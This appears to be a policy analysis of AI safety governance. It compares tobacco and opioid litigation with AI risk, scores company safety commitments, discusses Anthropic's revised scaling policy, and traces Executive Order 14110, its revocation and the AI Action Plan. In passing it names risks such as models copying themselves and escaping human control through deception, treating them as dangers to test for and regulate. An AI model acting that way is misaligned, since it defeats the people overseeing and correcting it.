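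A bankruptcy court approved a plan in 2021 under which the Sackler family would pay $4.3 billion and receive lifetime protection from opioid suits. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, and several states had not agreed to give up their claims. The family later raised its offer to as much as $6 billion. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy court could not release the Sacklers from claims without the claimants' consent.

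Purdue's final plan took effect on May 1, 2026 and provides at least $7.4 billion over 15 years, including at least $6.5 billion from the Sacklers. Anyone who turns down the money can still sue the family. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026) says the plan bars the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States and transfers Purdue's factories to a new company, Knoa Pharma. Knoa may not market opioids and has an independent monitor. Purdue and the Sacklers must also publish more than 30 million documents.

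Individual victims will get little from the opioid settlements. People harmed by prescribed Purdue opioids, or their survivors, can expect at most about $16,000 each if they can show the harm. The other major settlements pay individuals nothing.

### How long the changes took

| | Tobacco | Opioids |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm reach the public | Early 1950s | 2000 |
| First injury suit | 1954 | 2001 |
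| First state suit | 1994 | 2001 |
| First binding limits from litigation | 1998, on the major companies' marketing | 2007, on Purdue's claims about addiction |
| Later binding changes | 2009, FDA authority | 2022, national settlement; 2026, Purdue dissolved |
| Years from public reports to these changes | About 45 to 1998 and 55 to 2009 | 7 to 2007, 22 to 2022 and 26 to 2026 |
| Deaths | More than 20 million in roughly the half-century after 1964 | More than 900,000 since 1999 |

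Faster action would not have prevented all of these deaths. Smoking kills people decades after they start, so many who died after 1964 had already been smoking for years by then. Cigarette consumption per adult peaked around 1964, the year the Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and was falling long before any smoker won in court. The share of adults who smoked fell from roughly 42% in the early 1960s to 14% by 2020. Taxes, public information and bans on smoking in public places explain much of that decline.

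The number of avoidable opioid deaths is even harder to estimate. Most recent victims took illegal fentanyl, although many people with opioid addictions started on prescription pills. When Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush in 2010, some users switched to heroin, and one study that Engstrom and Rabin cite attributes most of the later rise in heroin deaths to the new pill. Tighter limits in 2001 would have kept some people from becoming addicted, but might also have led to deaths among people who were already addicted.

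Still, if earlier action had prevented just 1% of the tobacco deaths, it would have saved 200,000 people.

The opioid crisis also shows that safety rules are not enough. The FDA had to approve each drug, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) set production quotas and received reports on where manufacturers and distributors sent their pills. The DEA nonetheless authorised a large increase in oxycodone production between 2003 and 2013, and it made little use of those reports to find suspicious patterns.

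### Viscusi's criticism and the replies

In *Regulation through Litigation* (2002), the economist Kip Viscusi objected to governments using the threat of huge damages to make companies accept negotiated rules. Legislators vote on tax increases in public and can lose their seats over them, and agencies normally have to publish draft rules and consider comments. The tobacco settlement had the effects of both a tax and a set of rules, but state officials and company lawyers negotiated it without a legislative vote or a public comment process.

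Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, found that the tobacco settlement payments worked largely like an excise tax, so smokers, the people the companies had deceived, paid for much of the settlement. The payments also gave states a financial interest in continued cigarette sales. Viscusi and Hersch worried that the agreement might weaken competition, but they found no clear sign that the industry had become more concentrated. The companies' marketing budgets grew after the settlement, mainly because they offered more price discounts, which would have offset some of the price increase the settlement caused.

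Viscusi's defenders can answer few of the facts about who paid, but his opponents have a good answer to the charge that the states bypassed the legislature.

Congress had decades to regulate cigarettes but did not, and the states brought it the 1997 deal before they settled without Congress. Voters in most states elect their attorney general, so the officials who signed were at least partly accountable.

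Engstrom and Rabin make a broader reply, which they call the catalyst theory. They argue that lawsuits can draw attention to a danger, uncover what companies have hidden and turn public opinion against a powerful industry, making it easier for politicians to act. The tobacco documents are their best example. Almost 15 million are now online, and researchers and journalists have used them in more than 1,000 publications. It is less clear how much the suits contributed to the 2009 law, which passed 11 years after the settlement.

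The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Viscusi wanted legislatures and agencies to write the rules, and Engstrom and Rabin see litigation as a way to prompt government action rather than replace it.

### What a single catastrophe would lack

The government suits succeeded because there were many identifiable victims, the harm kept recurring, the companies had incriminating documents, and most of the companies could afford to pay. A single AI catastrophe, such as a pathogen attack that a model made possible, would meet only some of these conditions.

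An AI disaster would probably have identifiable victims. They might be more sympathetic in court than smokers or people with addictions, because they would not have chosen to use the product. But proving what caused their injuries could be harder. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and they could not make that kind of comparison for an event that had happened only once.

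The most important condition missing from a single AI catastrophe is repeated harm. Tobacco lawyers lost for 40 years and still did some good, because the companies were still selling cigarettes when the states finally won. The higher prices that followed discouraged people who would otherwise have smoked in 1999 or 2010. After a single catastrophe, even a quick victory in court would come too late for the people it killed, and could only make other developers more careful to avoid another.

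A court could order an AI developer to hand over its documents, including test results and staff messages. But discovery starts only after someone sues, which would usually be after the catastrophe. The tobacco files were useful because they came out while millions of people were still smoking. The developer might also have missed the danger, in which case its files would contain no evidence of a cover-up. A whistleblower could reveal a known danger earlier, as happened with tobacco in 1993.

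A defendant may also be unable to pay. The tobacco companies could promise $206 billion because they expected to sell cigarettes for another 25 years and could charge smokers more. A developer that could not pay from its existing assets might have too few customers left to raise the money from future sales. Purdue had to dissolve over a far smaller sum, and its owners paid most of the settlement.

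Litigation would be more likely to prevent a catastrophe if smaller accidents of the same kind came first. Suits over chatbots and social media already involve repeated harm and companies that can pay, and they may uncover documents about how AI companies handle risk. But a case about a chatbot's conversations with a teenager might not reveal whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

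## Company safety promises since 2023 and how well they were kept

Since 2023, AI developers have made safety promises to the White House, to foreign governments and in their own policies. Such promises can change how a company tests and releases a model before anyone is hurt, which most lawsuits cannot do.

### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

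The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts search new models for dangers, a practice called red-teaming. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the dangers to look for, including help with biological weapons, hacking, and a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. The last two commitments, to research risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, were looser.

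None of the eight promises required a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. Fortune (2023) reported that they also didn't specify who would audit the companies. The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company could match GPT-4, then the leading model, without having to run any of the promised tests. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

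Sixteen companies made a stronger promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed them to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, according to Total Telecom. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories included Mistral AI in Europe and Zhipu.ai in China, and the companies had not yet settled how much risk was too much.

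At the first of these summits, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not provided that access by late April 2024.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks by early 2026. By that count, at least four of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments still had none.

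### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest.

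The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The weakest category was protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its company scores fit the lower figure.)

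These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security would get a zero if it kept the details private, which it might have good reasons to do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish evidence. Some companies that scored zero on protecting model weights also build few models of their own.

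Other scores were probably too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, partly because those with no audio or image models passed automatically. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

A low score means more when a promise has to be public to work. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and such rewards attract few reports if outsiders don't know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list.

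Even a perfect score would not prove that the commitments changed anything. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what counts as compliance and require companies to publicly report their progress, perhaps after six months. The White House Accord of September 2026 partly meets these recommendations by promising outside audits.

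### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally based the safeguards a model needed on its abilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft, and would stop if they were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

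The exception was easy to miss because it was in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general pledge. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

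| Situation | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more capable model | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause |
| A rival is advancing without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic keeps its existing protections but need not adopt the stronger ones it recommends |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Same duty to pause | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
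| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Same duty to pause | Match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |

A "highly capable" model is one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Neither duty to delay applies if several companies are close to building such a model and one of them has weak safeguards. That seems the most likely situation in a close race, and it is also one of the most dangerous.

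Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The company had expected its capability thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade governments and other developers to act. But its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and those tests could not establish that the models were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The federal government had meanwhile moved towards promoting competitiveness. One company might also be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. Above all, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

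The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since that finding could require expensive safeguards or a pause. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

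Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the new policy because they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, in a way that a published report could not. They worried that other companies would weaken their promises without adding the new reporting that Anthropic had promised. They argued that if competition was the underlying problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

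They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They had never thought a pause was very likely, and they preferred an honest account of Anthropic's constraints to a promise it would not keep. The company also kept all its existing safeguards. This defence is reasonable, but it means that one of the industry's best-known safety promises was always weaker than many people believed.

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. The company published a long report in August 2026. In October it announced that it had met one roadmap goal ahead of schedule by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic sets these goals and judges whether it has met them, though outsiders have some role. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that METR, a nonprofit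 that evaluates AI models, questioned a Risk Report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Since April a trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request an outside review.

Anthropic had admitted to smaller lapses under the old policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

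### Why companies keep promises or loosen them

Employees can pressure a company because AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits who chose the company for a particular safety practice to tell the employers they turned down. He claims those employers then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some recruits mention safety to fit in at Anthropic. Either way, rivals have the most reason to copy practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice.

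Competition makes expensive promises harder to keep. Suppose two developers are equally advanced, and pausing would cost each one $1 billion if both paused but $5 billion if it paused alone. Each might pay $1 billion for more safety but not $5 billion. A promise to pause whenever the other does would suit both, but only if each could check that the other had stopped.

A delay at Anthropic in November 2026 showed that such checks are difficult. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, which he called substantial in a race where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release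 of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

So Anthropic was still willing to delay its own work after dropping its general pledge to pause. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or would see when training began. A rival deciding whether to wait would have to take Anthropic's word that it had delayed.

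Investors may encourage or discourage caution. Anthropic became a public company on November 19. In its filing before the share sale, it mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A false statement in such a filing can bring legal liability, so Tech Trenches thought that Anthropic probably had delayed something. Shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors reward caution because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

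### When a broken promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against some broken promises without any AI-specific law, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

The FTC has used this power against technology companies that broke privacy promises. It accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook settled, and the resulting order became final in 2012. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

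An AI developer that advertised safety tests it had never run would be vulnerable to a similar case. A developer that openly changed its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026, would be much harder to pursue, because a sincere promise does not become deceptive when the company later withdraws it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and most people who use a chatbot have probably never read its developer's safety framework. It is also hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise, such as the 2023 signatories' commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams".

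The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. A large penalty generally comes only if the company later violates an order, as with Facebook. State attorneys general can bring similar claims under state consumer protection laws, some of which allow fines for a first violation.

### Promises as evidence and as drafts for laws

Industry practice influences what courts count as reasonable care, but it does not bind them. In the classic example, a 1932 federal appeals case called *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the owners liable even though most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

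By the same reasoning, AI developers could not protect themselves from lawsuits simply by all lowering their promises together. If a developer ignored its own framework, an injured person could use the document to show that the developer knew about the danger and considered a particular safeguard practical. Many courts, however, treat a company's internal rules as evidence but don't let them set the legal standard alone. Courts have not settled how much weight an AI safety framework should carry. Because a promise could be used against them in a lawsuit, companies also have a reason to promise less or to describe their plans as goals.

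Voluntary commitments have had a clearer influence on legislation. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm DWT predicted that governments might use the White House commitments as a framework for later action. Company safety frameworks have since played that role. California and New York passed laws requiring large developers to publish such frameworks, and Williams and Freund describe the voluntary ones as a foundation for both laws.

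A law based on a voluntary framework may not make the original promises enforceable. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms thezvi reproduces, called this framework weaker than the company's main policy and objected that it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

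In the essay announcing the November delay, Amodei called for a law that would go beyond published frameworks. It would require developers to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block the work if the risks were unacceptable.

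## The 2023 executive order, its revocation and the AI Action Plan

For about a year, the federal government required developers to report on their largest training runs. President Biden created that requirement in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. Most of the rest of the order gave instructions to federal agencies.

### What companies had to report

The duty covered "dual-use foundation models", as defined in the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human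 control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it, so the order also used a threshold that developers can calculate in advance. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, such as additions and multiplications. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth as many. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

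A company that was developing such a model, or that showed it intended to, had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any model tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence events. But the order did not require them to run those tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen had no result to report. The order also gave Commerce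 no power to stop a training run or delay a release, even if the results were alarming.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity too. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at 40% of that speed. The government could have learned from these reports who was able to train a frontier model, including companies that had announced no plans to train one.

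### What only agencies had to do

Many of the order's safety provisions gave duties to federal agencies and placed none directly on companies. NIST had to write guidelines for safe development, and the Energy Department had to build tests for whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Every year, agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of using AI there.

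Some of these tasks could have led to binding rules. The Department of Homeland Security had to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and other officials had to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for infrastructure operators.

The order also used federal money to influence private behaviour. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require funding recipients to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. The requirement did not apply to laboratories that took no federal money.

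The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to work on testing and guidance. The institute could not require companies to give it access to their models, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to do so voluntarily. The institute and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

### A contested use of a 1950 statute

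The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information to study whether American industry can support national defence. Deliberately refusing to provide it is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the maximum fine is only $10,000.

Commerce began with a pilot survey in early 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions. Reporting future plans mattered because a developer with a large enough cluster could start and finish a training run between two reports.

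Critics argued that a law about military supply did not authorise a system for monitoring AI safety. Mondaq describes the proposal as an extension of Commerce's existing surveys of defence industries, and some of the questions fit that purpose well. The armed forces have an obvious interest in how many large computing clusters the country has, and in whether a foreign government could steal or sabotage a model they might use. It is harder to justify asking, in a study of industrial capacity, whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a pathogen. Commerce could reply that the military cannot rely on a model without knowing its dangers, but that argument would justify almost any safety question about any useful product.

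The government's legal position also weakened after Biden signed the order. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so a judge would have had to decide independently what the 1950 Defense Production Act allowed. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

### Revocation and review

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order revoking 78 of his predecessor's orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14110 was 59th on the list in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), between orders on COVID-19 vaccination and West Bank sanctions. In the opening statement, Trump attacked diversity programmes, immigration policy and climate policy, but did not mention AI.

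Trump could revoke the 2023 executive order without a vote in Congress or a public comment period. The Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule, so there was no final regulation to repeal. To repeal a final rule, officials would normally have had to publish the repeal and invite comments, though they could have stopped enforcing the rule in the meantime.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Three of Trump's advisers had to review that work and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind it where the law allowed. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how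 agencies used and bought AI, and it replaced both in April. The order also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", though no one had been legally required to follow the institute's standards.

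MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) disagreed, seeing a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

CAISI stayed within NIST and still tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, so MacKenzie is right about the centre's basic work. But its priorities changed, as Carvao says. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that omits the loss of human control, a risk named in Biden's order. He also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which could conflict with its job of finding faults in American models.

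### Safety in the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on July 23, is mainly about building data centres, removing regulations and competing with China. It also contains more on safety than Trump's earlier orders had suggested it would.

CAISI was to test frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and to look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign systems. The White House also wanted federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, keep their tests up to date and meet outside researchers at least twice a year to compare methods.

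The AI Action Plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research funder, to find ways to understand models, control them and make them harder to manipulate.

On biosecurity, the AI Action Plan went further than Biden's order. The order let research institutions meet the DNA screening requirement with a supplier's statement that it followed the rules. The plan called for customer checks and a way to enforce them. It also proposed that suppliers share data, which could help them catch someone who splits a suspicious order among several companies.

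The government's cybersecurity agency was to add AI failures to its incident response procedures. The Department of Homeland Security was to set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI security threats.

Nothing in the AI Action Plan required developers to test models or report training runs. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery described the plan as a set of nonbinding policy goals in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, and the American Action Forum thought its influence would be limited unless Congress legislated.

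### Deregulation and the states

In the plan, the White House told agencies across the government to identify and repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI. It told the FTC to review whether its past investigations and settlements had done the same, and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main guide to managing AI risks.

Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. But the plan also included a promise not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

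CFO Dive pointed out that the plan did not define a burdensome law or specify which funds were at risk. A state legislature therefore could not work out how much federal funding a new AI law might cost it. Just Security published an argument that these conditions were unconstitutional because Congress controls federal spending and had never authorised them.

### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

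The government acted quickly on several of the plan's deregulatory and political items. On the day the plan came out, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of ideological neutrality, and the budget office issued guidance that December. In September 2025, the White House science office asked the public which federal rules held AI back. In December, the FTC cancelled a settlement with Rytr, a company it had accused of providing a writing tool that helped people produce fake reviews. In Executive Order 14365, Trump also turned the threat to states' funding into a condition on broadband grants.

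The clearest progress on safety was in testing. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, covering their security weaknesses and their repetition of Chinese government narratives. It also continued to test American models by agreement, and in June 2026 Executive Order 14409 added a voluntary review of models' hacking abilities.

In May 2025, before the plan appeared, Trump gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace Biden's DNA screening framework. The deadline passed in August without a new framework. It is unclear how far agencies had got by late 2026 with the DARPA programme, the information-sharing centre or the new emergency procedures.

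| Duty or task | Under Biden | Under Trump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Companies had to report | No federal duty | Lost |
| Share red-team results | Companies had to share results of relevant tests | Companies share by agreement | Lost as a duty |
| Report large computing clusters | Owners had to report | No federal duty | Lost |
| Report foreign customers' training runs | Commerce had to propose a rule for cloud companies | Trump revoked the instruction | Lost |
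| Test models before release | AI Safety Institute, by agreement | CAISI, by agreement | Renamed, with different priorities |
| Screen synthetic DNA orders | Condition of federal research funding | Plan calls for stricter checks and enforcement | Kept as a goal, with the framework under revision |
| Manage agencies' own use of AI | Two budget office memoranda | Two new memoranda | Kept, with looser rules |
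| Publish guidance on AI risks | NIST expanded its voluntary guide | Plan tells NIST to remove some topics | Kept, with narrower aims |

### Was the order overreach?

In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump later called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly described Biden's approach as "permission-based regulation". These descriptions are hard to square with the order's text. Developers could train and release any model without permission, provided they reported what they were doing. The 10²⁶ threshold was also far too high to affect an ordinary start-up.

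A better argument against the order is that it prepared the way for heavier regulation without asking Congress. The Action Plan says it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and the order's instructions to recommend controls on dangerous models and work towards mandatory guidelines give that claim some support. If a president can use a military supply law to demand safety tests from AI companies, a later president could use it to demand much else. The computing threshold was also crude, because a harmless model might exceed it and a smaller, more efficient model could escape the duty despite being dangerous.

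Revoking the order did, however, remove the only general federal requirement for companies to tell the government about a frontier model while they were training it. Voluntary testing is a poor substitute, because a developer can decline to take part or wait until the model is almost ready for release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) told the White House that the AI Safety Institute could keep it accurately informed about how new models were changing the risks. But the institute could do that only for models it was able to examine.

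How much the government lost in practice is uncertain, since companies' reports were not public and few if any models released before the revocation had passed the threshold. In February 2025, a month after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimated had passed the threshold, taking well over 10²⁶ operations to train.

On the merits, the case for a reporting duty seems stronger than the case against it. Reports narrow the gap in knowledge between companies and officials that Shavell described, without telling companies how to build their models. The legal objection to Biden imposing the duty through a 1950 statute was serious, but Congress could have met it by passing its own reporting law, which would also have survived a change of president.

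## The case for a market-led system

Advocates of a market-led system want to let companies build and sell AI without first getting official approval. They still want laws against fraud and other misconduct enforced, and most would let people sue over at least some injuries. Some also want the government to license private organisations to inspect developers. Their best-known precedent is American internet policy in the 1990s.

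### The internet precedent

On July 1, 1997, the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a set of principles for business on the internet. The first principle was that the private sector should lead. Officials reasoned that online businesses had to change as quickly as the technology, so regulations would probably be out of date before they took effect. President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow the principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

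Clinton's officials still expected the government to prevent fraud and protect consumers. They worried that differences between local tort laws, which govern most injury lawsuits, would make litigation more expensive. They also promised to reconsider their approach to privacy if companies failed to protect it themselves.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, favours a similar approach to AI. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless there is a strong case that serious harm will follow.

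Critics can answer that waiting for problems to appear works only if the government then acts. Congress passed a children's privacy law in 1998 but no general privacy law in the next 25 years. Advocates reply that American internet companies led the world during that time. The policy probably helped them, but so did a large domestic market and plentiful investment.

### Limited knowledge and outdated tests

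Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which Shavell counted as a reason to prefer lawsuits to safety rules. Dean Ball, who later helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that government agencies adopt new technology slowly and that Congress often underfunds them. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips with old computer systems and too little money, even though both parties support those controls.

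Officials' lack of knowledge could instead be a reason to make developers tell them more. Ball also concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes managed to hire good staff. He replies that developers will share sensitive information more freely with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them.

Early rules may also lock in the wrong tests. Several, including Biden's order, relied on thresholds for the amount of computing used in training. Developers then began making "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. According to Ball, many of the thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier.

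*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a very specific Chinese standard, which requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Companies know exactly what to do, but the standard's effect on the quality and cost of their models is unknown.

A law could avoid this problem by setting a goal and letting developers choose how to meet it, but someone would still have to decide whether they had met it. At the December 2026 panel that Keith reported on, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Ball would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, since companies change less often.

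### Costs for smaller companies

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over far more sales than a start-up can. Schruers argued that inconsistent state rules are particularly expensive for small businesses and might drive some out of certain states. A rule meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore protect them from competition.

Ball acknowledges that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out rivals. He expects more pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching. For example, lawyers might ask a central AI regulator to require a licensed lawyer to review any legal advice a model gives.

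Congress could reduce the burden on start-ups by exempting them. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast. Ball replies that a fixed threshold covers smaller companies as the frontier moves. To keep start-ups exempt, Congress would have to raise the threshold every few years.

### Existing law and the courts

Many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. Prosecutors don't need a new AI law to charge someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud.

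Relying on existing law is harder when AI causes harm at scale. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Police would have to respond to each one, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent the next 10,000. Advocates of relying on existing law can reply that victims may also be able to sue the developer. Ball considers it almost certain that tort law already makes developers liable for some harms.

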